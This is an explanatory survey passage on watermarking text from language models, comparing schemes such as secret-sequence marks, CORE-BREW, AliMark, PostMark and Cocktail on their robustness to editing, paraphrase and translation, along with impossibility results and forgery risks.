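Some designs avoid hashing the preceding tokens. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, give the provider a long secret sequence instead. Each entry holds a random number for every token in the vocabulary. The software starts each response at a random entry, say the 57th. It uses that entry to choose the first token, the 58th to choose the second and so on, with a rule equivalent to Aaronson's.

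Replacing a token now spoils the evidence only at that position, as with Unigram. But this design, unlike Unigram, favours different tokens at different positions, so nobody can recover the secret by counting common words.

The detector has no record of where in the sequence the response started, so it compares the text with the sequence from every possible starting point and keeps the best match. With a simple comparison, adding a token in the middle of a 200-token text shifts everything after it by one place, so at most half the text matches from any starting point. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore allow the detector to skip tokens in the text or entries in the sequence, with a fixed penalty per skip. This is a form of Levenshtein distance, which spell-checkers use to recognise a word with a missing or extra letter.

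"Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models" proves that the watermark leaves the probabilities of a response unchanged up to the length of the secret sequence, and that marked text, if long enough, will with high probability match the true sequence better than an unrelated one. On two models without instruction training, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector reliably found the mark at a p-value of 0.01 in texts of 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens.

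That is far better than anything in the tables above, and most of the difference comes from how unpredictable the text is. If every token were a choice among ten equally likely ones, Aaronson's rule would put a 35-token text 11.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, and losing half the signal would still leave 5.7. Chat models produce much more predictable text. On Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, the detector caught only about 25% of unedited responses, whose median length was around 100 tokens. For a chat provider, that 25% is more relevant than the 35-token figure.

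Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a secret sequence of 256 entries worked well in practice. Trying every starting point amounts to 256 tests, which raises the 1% threshold from z = 2.33 to about 3.95, so unedited text has to be almost three times as long for the same chance of detection. The secret sequence is still better for edited text. With the signal from the green-list example and a quarter of the tokens replaced, a 400-token text would score 4.5 and be detected. At a context width of four, the same text would score 1.4, below its threshold of 2.33, and be missed.

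The search also takes far more computation. With skips allowed, comparing a 200-token text with one starting point means filling a table of about 40,000 cells, and 256 starting points need about 10 million. To obtain a p-value, the detector repeats the search with unrelated random sequences and counts how often they match as well as the real one. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 5,000 random sequences, which requires filling about 50 billion cells if the detector runs every search directly. Even then, the smallest p-value it can report is about one in 5,000. A university that wants a p-value of one in a million before it accuses a student would need about a million random sequences or a formula for the distribution of scores.

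### Pseudorandom error-correcting codes

Error-correcting codes protect data sent over noisy lines by adding redundancy, so that the receiver can correct some of the errors. The simplest code repeats each bit five times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. A watermark designer could treat an editor's changes as noise and use the same method, but an observer would soon notice the regular pattern that repetition creates.

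Christ and Gunn (2024) proposed pseudorandom error-correcting codes, whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key. In their main construction, the key is a list of small groups of positions, and most groups contain an even number of ones. The detector checks whether this holds for well over half of them.

The sampling software follows the code as far as the model's probabilities allow. Suppose tokens are single bits and the model would write a 1 with a probability of 90%. If the code calls for a 1, the software always writes it. If the code calls for a 0, the software still writes a 1 in 80% of cases. The average is 90%, which matches the model's probability, but the text agrees with the code only 60% of the time. A predictable passage therefore contains errors, like a message sent over a noisy line, even before anybody edits it.

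A group of $w$ positions still gives evidence only if all of them are intact, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^w$. This is the formula for hashed contexts with $w$ in place of $h+1$. Small groups survive editing better but are easier for an attacker to find. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites these codes as an example of an inherent trade-off between robustness and looking random.

Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers a constant share of random substitutions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended it to insertions and to edits an adversary chooses, provided the vocabulary is large enough for the desired level of security. Both guarantees hold for sufficiently long text with enough entropy. Neither gives a minimum number of tokens, so a provider can't use them to tell whether the mark in a 200-token answer would survive.

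### CORE-BREW

CORE-BREW uses an ordinary error-correcting code and has been tested at a length of 500 tokens. It also carries a short message, such as part of a user's identifier. The key splits the vocabulary once into a list for 0 and a list for 1. Each block of 63 tokens encodes 7 bits of data, and the decoder can correct up to 15 wrong bits per block.

A fixed boost would make some bits much more reliable than others, because the lists start with different probabilities at each position. CORE-BREW instead adjusts the boost so that the correct list gets 90% of the probability. If that list starts with 50%, its logits rise by 2.2, and if it starts with 20%, they rise by 3.6. CORE-BREW skips positions where the model is nearly certain. The boost distorts the model's probabilities, and Kim and colleagues found that a language model predicted the marked text less well than unmarked text.

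To handle insertions and deletions, the detector tries shifting each block by up to ten positions in either direction. It accepts a block only if the block decodes to the exact codeword the key assigns there, and one accepted block is enough to flag the text. An unmarked block comes within 15 errors of its codeword about twice in 100,000 tries. A 500-token text has seven full blocks, each with 21 possible shifts, so the basic decoder should wrongly flag about 0.3% of unmarked texts. In the experiments on edited text, the false positive rate stayed below 1%.

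Kim and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B with prompts from two collections, C4 (web pages) and OpenGen (Wikipedia articles).

| Edit to 10% of tokens | Detected, C4 | Detected, OpenGen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 98.2% |
| Substitution | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Insertion | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Deletion | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Deletion seems to have done no harm, perhaps because the detector tried different shifts for insertions and deletions but not for substitutions. The result for substitution is surprisingly poor. If every position carried the mark at 90%, replacing a tenth of the tokens would leave about 9 errors per block, well within the 15 that the decoder can correct. The skipped positions probably explain the poor result, since they match the code only by chance and so use up many of those 15 corrections.

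Encoding a message also makes the mark less robust. Even if only half the positions carried the mark, counting how many of the 500 tokens matched their codewords would give z = 8 after 10% substitution, enough to detect practically every marked text. CORE-BREW misses about 30% because it needs at least one block to decode correctly. Counting matches would therefore be better for a provider that only wants to know whether its model produced a text.

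## Testing whether the mark survives paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase changes something in almost every phrase, while scattered edits leave many phrases intact. Suppose someone rewrites "The committee postponed its decision until the new figures were available" as "The committee put off deciding until it had the new figures". Six of the eleven words in the new sentence come from the old one, but a token keeps its signal only if the tokens in its context also survive. If each word is one token, a watermark with a context width of one keeps three of the ten word pairs ("The committee", "the new" and "new figures"). A watermark with a width of four loses its whole signal, because it needs five original words in a row and the longest run here is three.

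In a longer text, some signal usually survives because names, technical terms and set phrases are hard to replace. A single long word can preserve several tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore expect paraphrase to dilute the mark, and they calculate how much extra text makes up for it. If tokens are green a fraction ε more often than chance, the text reaches a given z, on average, after

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}$$

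tokens. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 31.5% of the tokens in a paraphrase are green, so that ε is 0.26. The text then needs about 240 tokens to reach the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and about 800 for a rate of one in 100,000.

### An early dispute about paraphrase

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs. Its paraphrases kept the meaning and easily evaded the detectors of the time. As a defense, they proposed storing a language model's responses and searching them for any close in meaning to the text being checked.

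Later that year, "On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" reached a more hopeful conclusion about a green list with a context width of one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had the same paraphrasing model, a general-purpose chat model and 14 graduate students rewrite marked text. The students, competing for three $100 gift certificates, tried to remove the mark while keeping the meaning and length, and they weakened it more than either model did. The detector still found the mark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

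For the machine paraphrases, the study mostly reports the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC was above 99.9% before paraphrasing. Machine paraphrasing lowered it by 5 to 15 percentage points for 200-token texts and by less than 10 points for 600-token texts.

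Much of the disagreement comes from differences in text length and false positive rate. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the average human paraphrase, at 800 tokens, just reaches the threshold for a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

| Length of paraphrase (tokens) | AUC | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | Detected at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 21% | 0.3% |
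| 200 | 93% | 42% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 98% | 75% | 11% |
| 800 | 99.9% | 97% | 50% |
| 1,600 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

With the same watermark and the same writers, a researcher who tested 200-token paraphrases at the stricter false-positive rate would conclude that paraphrasing removes the mark, while one who tested 800-token paraphrases at a 1% rate would conclude that the mark survives.

The choice of paraphraser also affects the result. The chat model tended to summarise long passages, so a 600-token response left only about 300 tokens to test. Eight hundred tokens is roughly 600 English words, a realistic length for an essay but not for most emails. The result may also be too optimistic for textGrain and SynthID-Text, because their context width of four makes their marks more vulnerable to the same rewriting.

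Kirchenbauer and colleagues also inserted watermarked passages into human-written documents. For a 600-token document with 150 watermarked tokens, their introduction reports an AUC above 95%, but their results section reports one below 85%. In 1,000-token documents, a detector that searched for the highest-scoring stretch of text clearly beat the ordinary z-test when only a tenth of the document was watermarked. Krishna and colleagues' method, which searches a store of the model's past responses, did at least as well as the watermark on machine paraphrases. It did worse on these mixed documents because each added human sentence makes a document less similar to the stored response. A provider that could justify keeping its users' conversations would therefore gain something from using both methods.

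### When the AUC looks tolerable and detection fails

A newer test shows how misleading the AUC can be. Diffusion language models start with a response full of blanks and fill them in, though not strictly from left to right. Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, compared three watermarks for these models: their own green list, an earlier green list, and dgMARK, which hides its signal in the order the model fills the blanks. They generated 270 marked responses of up to 256 tokens with each watermark and had another language model paraphrase them. Detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate.

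| Watermark | Detected before | Detected after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier green list | 96.3% | 8.5% | 71.2% |
| Kim and colleagues' green list | 98.5% | 4.1% | 67.3% |
| dgMARK | 91.1% | 2.2% | 52.4% |

A detector that flagged 1% of texts at random would catch about 3 of the 270. The best of these detectors caught 23, and dgMARK's caught 6. The earlier green list had a slightly higher AUC, 74.9%, when the model filled the blanks in random order.

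An AUC of 71% overstates how usable the detector is because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones no provider would use because they would flag a third of all human writing. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 71.2% means that marked texts score 0.79 standard deviations above unmarked ones on average. The threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts is 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average, and only about 6% of marked texts reach it. Catching half of them at that threshold would require an AUC of 95%.

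Real scores can be worse than this calculation suggests. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the SimMark watermark on web text. After a mild paraphrase, its AUC was 97.4%. But it caught only 6.6% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 58.2% at 5%. Even without paraphrasing, it caught 13.8% at the 1% rate. A few human texts with unusually high scores can raise the 1% threshold while barely changing the AUC. This test used 500 human texts, so the five highest scores determine that threshold.

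### How much detection varies between tests

Other recent tests found higher detection rates after paraphrase. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) watermarked mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. They trained three secret experts to favour a fixed green list. To test a text, the detector runs it through the model, finds where those experts are active and checks the tokens that follow. The mark is in the model's weights, so it remains if someone steals the model and runs it with ordinary sampling software.

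At a nominal 1% false positive rate, paraphrasing reduced detection from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased in the same way. On a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt.

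This mark may have survived better than the diffusion marks because its green list never changes, so a favoured word still counts when the words around it change. But the studies also used different models and paraphrasers, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a much greater loss. Paraphrasing removed the mark from every text in which the detector had found a green list or Unigram mark, and from 58 of 59 texts in which it had found SynthID. The test may overstate the loss because it excluded paraphrases that changed too few words, which are the most likely to keep the mark. The marks also seem to have been weak from the start. About 70% of the texts were "uncertain" both before and after paraphrasing, and only 24% moved from "detected" to "uncertain".

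The model that writes the text can make as much difference as the choice of watermark. In *PostMark*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) had two versions of Llama-3-8B, from before and after alignment training, continue encyclopedia passages. A chat model then paraphrased the continuations sentence by sentence. Before paraphrasing, each of the three watermarks in the table was detectable in at least 98% of texts at a 1% false positive rate.

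| Watermark | Detected after paraphrase, unaligned model | Detected after paraphrase, aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, context width of one | 74.8% | 21.6% |
| Unigram | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| Aaronson's rule, context width of one | 36.6% | 4.8% |

The unaligned model averaged 3.6 bits of entropy per token and the aligned one 1.6. An unedited response can have far more signal than the detector needs, so the aligned model's lower entropy affects detection only when paraphrasing has removed most of the signal. Providers serve aligned models, so the last column is the relevant one. Unigram's 93.4% is less impressive than it looks because many of its texts from the unaligned model were repetitive.

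A better detector can recover part of the loss if the text is long. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes a detector that combines 20 features of the text instead of using one overall z-score. On 1,500-token texts that a language model had paraphrased once, it caught 84% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 42% for the z-score.

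### Marking whole sentences

If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words, a provider could put the mark in the meaning. *SemStamp* (2023) does this one sentence at a time:

1. An encoder, a separate model, turns the previous sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The software divides the space of possible vectors into regions. The region of the previous sentence and the secret key determine which regions are valid for the next one.
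3. The language model writes a candidate sentence. If its vector falls outside the valid regions, the software discards it and asks for another.
4. To test a text, the detector counts how many sentences fall in valid regions.

If a quarter of the regions are valid, the model has to write four candidates per sentence on average. The detector gets only one piece of evidence per sentence, so short texts provide weak evidence. For a four-sentence reply, the strongest possible result is that all four sentences are in valid regions, which has a one in 256 probability of happening by chance.

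*k-SemStamp* (2024) bases the regions on clusters of sentences from one kind of text, such as news. The model then needs fewer attempts to find a valid sentence, and the mark survives paraphrase better. The mark loses some of this robustness on other kinds of text, which is a drawback for a general-purpose chatbot.

Both methods have the same weakness as hashed tokens, but at the level of sentences. When a paraphraser splits one sentence into two, the sentence after them has a different predecessor, so the detector checks it against the wrong regions. Li and colleagues found that most paraphrases by a chat model changed the number of sentences. Randomly deleting 20% of the sentences reduced SemStamp's detection rate to around 50%, even at a 5% false positive rate.

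### AliMark

Li and colleagues' own method, AliMark, replaces the dependence on the previous sentence with a secret sequence of bits, much as Kuditipudi and colleagues did for tokens. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates. The software reads eight bits from each candidate's vector and keeps a candidate with the most matches to the next eight bits of the sequence. The detector lines up the text's bits with the secret sequence, allowing for missing or extra sentences. It also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in half, and it keeps the highest score.

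The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, with the AUC in brackets. OPT-1.3B generated a 12-sentence continuation of each of 500 openings from BookSum, a literary collection.

| Watermark | Unedited | Paraphrased sentence by sentence | Paraphrased as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% (100%) | 1.0% (55%) | 0% (46%) |
| SynthID-Text | 100% (100%) | 5.8% (91%) | 0% (63%) |
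| SemStamp | 91.4% (98%) | 65.8% (94%) | 17.0% (78%) |
| AliMark | 100% (100%) | 93.8% (99.8%) | 60.2% (96%) |

AliMark is the most robust of the four, but its robustness varies with the text. On web pages, its detection rate was 36.0% after the whole text was paraphrased at once. When the same pages were paraphrased sentence by sentence, PMark, an earlier sentence-level watermark, had a higher detection rate than AliMark (78.6% versus 69.6%).

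The software can generate the 64 candidates for each sentence in parallel from one shared context, but this still takes much more computation than generating one sentence, and the user has to wait until each sentence is complete. Using fewer candidates weakens the mark. With eight candidates instead of 64, detection after whole-text paraphrase fell from 66.6% to 29.6% at a 5% false positive rate. If the bits behaved like fair coin tosses, the best of 64 candidates would match at least seven of the eight bits 90% of the time, compared with 25% for the best of eight.

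An aligned model would probably do worse, because it often writes nearly the same sentence each time, and 64 near-copies have nearly the same bits. Li and colleagues tested AliMark on models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, so its performance on a large commercial chatbot is still unknown.

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) takes another approach to robustness by marking parts of sentences and using the same valid regions throughout. Detection of unedited text stayed between 94% and 97% at a 5% false positive rate. Its measure of fidelity was lower than that of the SemStamp methods it builds on, at 78.6% compared with 80.4% in one version and 76.2% compared with 80.6% in the other.

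### PostMark

PostMark, a watermark by Chang and colleagues, needs only the finished response. An encoder turns the response into a vector, and a secret table of 3,266 words supplies a list of words for that vector. The software keeps the words that best fit the topic and asks a second language model to work them into the text. By default, the number of inserted words is 12% of the response's length. The detector computes the list again from the text it receives and checks how many of the words, or close synonyms, are present. A paraphrase should have nearly the same vector and therefore nearly the same list.

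A customer could apply PostMark to an API's output without the provider's help. It also depends little on the entropy of the original model. With the aligned Llama model from the earlier comparison, 46.4% of marked texts were detectable after paraphrase, more than with any of the three older watermarks. With GPT-4, 59.4% were detectable on the same task. Those texts were paraphrased sentence by sentence, so the 59.4% is not comparable with AliMark's 60.2% for whole-text paraphrases.

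Inserting more words makes the mark more robust but reduces quality. The table shows results for GPT-4. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a language model judged the marked text at least as good as the original.

| Words inserted | Detected after paraphrase | At least as good as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20.8% | 84% |
| 12% | 59.4% | 64% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 62% |
| 30% | 98% | 55% |

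At the default setting, GPT-4's responses grew from 301 to 507 tokens on average. Some additions were harmless synonyms, but others were new claims, such as a sentence about an air force officer's attention to detail in his biography. In a test on biographies written by the aligned Llama model, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 40.2% to 37.3%, about the same drop as with a green list or Unigram.

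Generating and marking a response took 36.6 seconds, compared with 17.5 seconds using a green list. The calls to outside models cost about 3.7 cents per response. That is affordable for a press release, but at a hundred million responses a day the calls would cost about $3.7 million daily.

### The risks of marking meaning

A watermark that survives rewording also helps forgers. Anyone can add "not" to a marked response without removing a token-level watermark, since one word barely changes the score. If the watermark is in the text's meaning, a forger can also change the style and much of the wording and still pass the result off as the provider's.

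Fixed secrets add to this risk. AliMark's sequence starts at the same place for every response, so every first sentence is meant to encode the same eight bits. Someone who collects many opening sentences might work out which meanings the key favours, much as an attacker can recover Unigram's list from word counts. PostMark's table is harder to infer because the words vary with the topic, but PostMark selected two of them for more than 20% of GPT-4's responses.

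Sentence marks also carry a greater risk that a fixed key will tip a model towards refusing or answering, because they select what the model tells the user. If the model refuses a borderline request in half of the 64 candidate openings and agrees to it in the other half, the two groups have different vectors, and AliMark's fixed starting point could favour the same group in every conversation. Li and colleagues found that AliMark hardly changed perplexity, but perplexity doesn't measure how often a model refuses.

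### Translation

Translation replaces nearly every token, so little of a token-level mark can survive outside names, numbers and borrowed words. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) tested three watermarks on 200-token responses. The correlation between the mark's strength before and after translation was generally below 0.3, and in most settings the strength changed by more than 80%. Translating into a similar language did not help significantly. Related languages share some vocabulary, but a hashed watermark depends on the same tokens appearing in the same order.

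SIR, which computes its boosts from the meaning of the preceding text instead of from a hash of the tokens, was the most robust of the three, but it also weakened considerably. A sentence mark might do better if its encoder gave a sentence and its translation similar vectors. A provider would have to test that separately, because a mark's robustness to English paraphrase doesn't show that it survives translation.

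If another provider's marked model does the translating, that provider's detector would flag the text and the first provider's probably would not.

Most watermarking research focuses on English, as Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. This focus leaves a serious gap for providers that mark text under European law, because the EU has 24 official languages.

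### A sound test

A provider that wants to know how its own mark holds up can avoid most of the problems in these studies:

1. Generate text with the model, settings and languages of the real service. Measure detection on unedited text first, and report later results as a share of all marked texts, including those the detector missed at the start.
2. Include short replies as well as essays, and record the length after rewriting, because paraphrasers often shorten text.
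3. Test sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, whole-text paraphrase, rewriting by people and translation separately. An average over all four would hide the worst result.
4. Check that each rewritten text keeps the original meaning, with people reviewing a sample. Don't discard a paraphrase because it changed too little, since ordinary users make light changes too.
5. Rewrite unmarked text in the same way and measure false positives on it. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, tested a mark that steers a model's internal activations. It survived paraphrase better than a green list, but its score fell slightly when they paraphrased the human texts as well.
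6. Use enough unmarked texts for the chosen false positive rate. At 0.1%, a test needs 10,000 texts to produce about ten false positives. Set the threshold on one group of texts and check it on another.
7. Repeat the test with several keys. Gloaguen and colleagues used five, with 1,000 texts for each model and language, and reported the lowest detection rate at every false positive rate from one in a million to 10%.
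8. Publish the detection rate at the false positive rate that the service will use, with its margin of error. For a rate near 35% measured on 500 independent texts, the margin is about four percentage points either way. The AUC can go beside it but should never replace it.

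## What no text watermark can guarantee

Tests with a few paraphrasers can't show how well a watermark would withstand every possible rewriter. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without making the text worse.

The theorem rules out strong watermarks, which would survive any change an attacker with limited computing power could make without noticeably lowering the text's quality. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as random substitutions in up to a quarter of the tokens. All the robustness guarantees described so far are for weak watermarks.

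### The impossibility theorem

Someone who wants an unmarked essay doesn't need a paraphrase of the marked one. Any essay that would earn the same grade will do. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the attacker's success by quality, not by meaning, and make two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed response is at least as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality, and a long series of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

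The attacker repeatedly changes the text, undoing any change that lowers its quality. This is a random walk through the good responses. After enough steps, the current text no longer depends on the starting text, a property called mixing. Since the attacker chose every change without the key, the final text is no more connected to the key than unwatermarked text is. The detector flags such texts only at its false positive rate, so if that rate is 1%, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time.

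The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half of that, 49.5%, because it assumes that the walk works from responses of at least median quality. A fuller version gets arbitrarily close to 99% by assuming that the walk works from nearly all responses.

An artificial example shows how mixing erases a watermark. Suppose a 200-token text has several equally good words for every position, and the attacker redraws one random position at a time. After 600 redraws, about 5% of positions remain untouched. With a single fixed green list, a z of 4.24 would fall to about 0.2. Real prose mixes far more slowly because each new word has to fit the words around it. The theorem describes how the number of attempts grows with the mixing time but gives no figure for real text.

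If the judge is unreliable, the attacker either accepts damaging changes and ends up with a worse text, or rejects good changes and makes little progress. The second assumption fails if the good responses form separate groups with no good versions in between. The walk then stays in the group where it started, and the text may keep its watermark. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small edits, which would probably pass through a muddle of both. A prompt with only one right answer also breaks the second assumption, but that answer has no room for a watermark.

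### Do the assumptions hold?

In a trial on Llama-2-7B, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average z-score of text with a green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.63, and GPT-4 rated the changed texts only slightly worse. They count this as success because 1.63 is below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. But with an average so close to the threshold, nearly half the texts probably still scored above it.

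Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with three watermarks. To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, made between 100 and 1,000 successive changes to one, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. The model was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the rest, which shows that the walks had not mixed.

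The automatic judges were also poor. The best had an F1 score of 77.4% against human verdicts. The attacks used a cheaper, less accurate judge, and in about a third of the cases where it approved a changed text, people preferred the original. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or about 10% after human reviewers excluded the texts that had become worse.

These results show that the theorem's procedure worked badly with the tools of the time, not that the watermarks were strong. A story can lose its watermark and still keep the plot that reveals its origin. The 10% is also an average of results that range from 0% to 49%, depending on the watermark and the kind of change, and each result is based on at most 20 reviewed texts. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

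The theorem matters most when the attacker has no unmarked model as good as the marked one, because an attacker with such a model could use it to generate a new answer.

### When machines write like people

Detection has a separate limit, because even the best possible detector gets worse as AI text comes to resemble human text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measuring the difference between the two kinds of text by the total variation distance, $V$. This is the largest difference, over all collections of texts, between the probability that the model writes a text in the collection and the probability that a person does. $V$ is 0 if the model writes exactly like people and 1 if the two never write the same text.

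The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most $V$. Averaging over all false positive rates gives

$$\text{AUC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + V - \frac{V^2}{2}$$

| $V$ | AUC, at most | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 91% |

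The proof doesn't show that AI text is converging on human text. Sadasivan and colleagues' evidence for that comes from tests on an artificial language and on GPT-2 models, whose vocabulary they merged into five groups to make the calculation feasible. Larger models came closer to the original text in both tests. We can infer little about current chatbots from these results, because alignment training narrows a model's choices and may move its writing away from the full range of human styles.

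Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a tester often has more than one text. Someone checking a social media account can collect hundreds of posts, and small differences add up. For collections of $n$ independent posts, the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. Leaving out constants, reaching an AUC of $A$ takes

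$$n \approx \frac{1}{V^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-A}$$

posts. For an AUC of 99%, that is about 460 posts at $V = 0.1$ and 1,840 at $V = 0.05$. If the posts resemble one another, the tester needs more.

In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised the AUC from 73% to 97%. This gain is surprisingly large, since with normally distributed scores, a second independent passage should raise the AUC to only about 81%. It may be because they built the pairs from a limited set of passages, so the same passage could appear in both training and testing.

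The reply doesn't contradict the bound, because it changes the detector's input. This helps a platform looking for automated accounts, but a teacher with one essay can't collect 459 more by the same undisclosed author.

### What a secret key changes

A watermark can keep $V$ high even if the model writes exactly like a person. In the earlier textGrain example, a marked text had about 70 favoured words in a hundred and an unmarked one about 50. For anyone with the key, $V$ is then about 0.96. Without the key, the marked text looks like any other. The provider creates this difference, so it doesn't disappear as models write more like people, but it shrinks when the text leaves little choice of words.

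The bound applies again once the text is rewritten, because the detector must then distinguish the rewritten text from human writing. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) explains that the detector must either miss rewritten AI text or flag human text. If $V$ between rewritten and human text is 0.1, a detector that catches half of the rewritten texts must also flag at least 40% of comparable human texts.

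### Surviving edits and resisting forgery

A robust watermark can also survive edits that change the text's meaning, a risk that paraphrase tests don't measure. Suppose a marked 200-token answer with a z of 4.24 includes the sentence "This medicine is not safe for children", and someone deletes "not". Even with a context width of four, z only falls to about 4.15. The detector still finds the provider's mark, but the text now contains dangerous advice that the provider's model never gave. Researchers call this attack piggyback spoofing, and it requires no key or knowledge of how the watermark works.

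Unlike a robust watermark, signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to remove. The European Commission's expert study covers watermarks, marks in a model's weights, metadata, logging and detectors of AI style. In it, Puccetti finds throughout that robust marks can be forged and that marks nobody can forge are easy to remove. He concludes that existing methods come close to meeting each of the AI Act's requirements individually, but that none meets them all.

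Combining a watermark with signed metadata helps only while both are present. As Puccetti points out, a forger can remove the metadata and then edit the text. The result looks like an ordinary copied passage, because copying also removes metadata. With some schemes, forgers don't need an existing response, because they can learn the watermark's patterns from enough output.

Puccetti recommends using both metadata and watermarks for general-purpose text, but metadata alone for sensitive documents such as medical reports. That seems right, because changing one word in a medical report can do more harm than losing the mark.

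The study also finds that no method works across companies unless they cooperate. One proposal is for a trusted authority to run a public verifier that would check any metadata first and then send the text to each participating provider's detector. The verifier would have to correct for the number of tests it runs, just as a detector that tries several keys must.

### A durable mark and a fragile one

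A provider can reduce the conflict by putting two marks in the same text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Cocktail, which combines a durable mark with one that breaks when somebody edits the text. Cocktail uses the same kind of tournament as SynthID-Text, with 30 layers divided between two keys. The hash covers only the preceding token in the durable layers but the whole response so far in the fragile ones, so changing one word spoils the fragile signal at every later position.

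The detector checks the durable signal first. If that signal is too weak, it reports "no watermark". Otherwise, it uses the fragile signal to decide between "intact" and "tampered". Both hashes are computed from a standardised version of the text that ignores differences such as extra spaces and lookalike letters from other alphabets, so a change no reader could see doesn't cause a false alarm.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B. They altered marked texts by replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or by having another model reverse the sentiment. At thresholds that misclassified 1% of intact texts as tampered, Cocktail flagged between 89.5% and 100% of the altered texts, while detection based on the score of a single ordinary watermark flagged at most 23.1%. Text marked with Cocktail had about the same perplexity as text marked with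 the other watermarks.

The durable and fragile watermarks share the available entropy, so strengthening one weakens the other. On news text from Llama, changing the ratio of durable to fragile layers from 1:1 to 4:1 raised detection after paraphrase from 82.0% to 92.4%, but lowered the share of sentiment reversals flagged from 99.4% to 97.2%.

The tests don't include deleting a single "not". Replacing 5% of 300 tokens at random puts the first change at about the twentieth token on average and destroys nearly all of the fragile signal. A single change nine tenths of the way through leaves about 90% of the signal, so the altered text could easily pass as intact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with late edits and suggest scoring the end of the text separately.

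The detector can also return "tampered" for honest uses. Correcting a typo near the start would trigger this verdict. So would accurately quoting a passage from the middle of a response, because the detector lacks the text that came before. The verdict means only that the text is not the complete original, but a reader could easily mistake it for an accusation.

An exact digital signature embedded in the text would be stricter, but earlier attempts had serious problems. When Feng and colleagues tested one such design, Bileve, its signature failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts because the detector split the text into different tokens from those the model had generated. Bileve's text also had a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Cocktail's.

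### When anyone can run the model

Most of these designs assume that the provider runs the model. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone can run it on their own computer. Whoever runs the model controls the sampling and can leave out the watermarking step with no loss of text quality. For these models, Puccetti therefore suggests structural marking, which puts the mark in the weights themselves.

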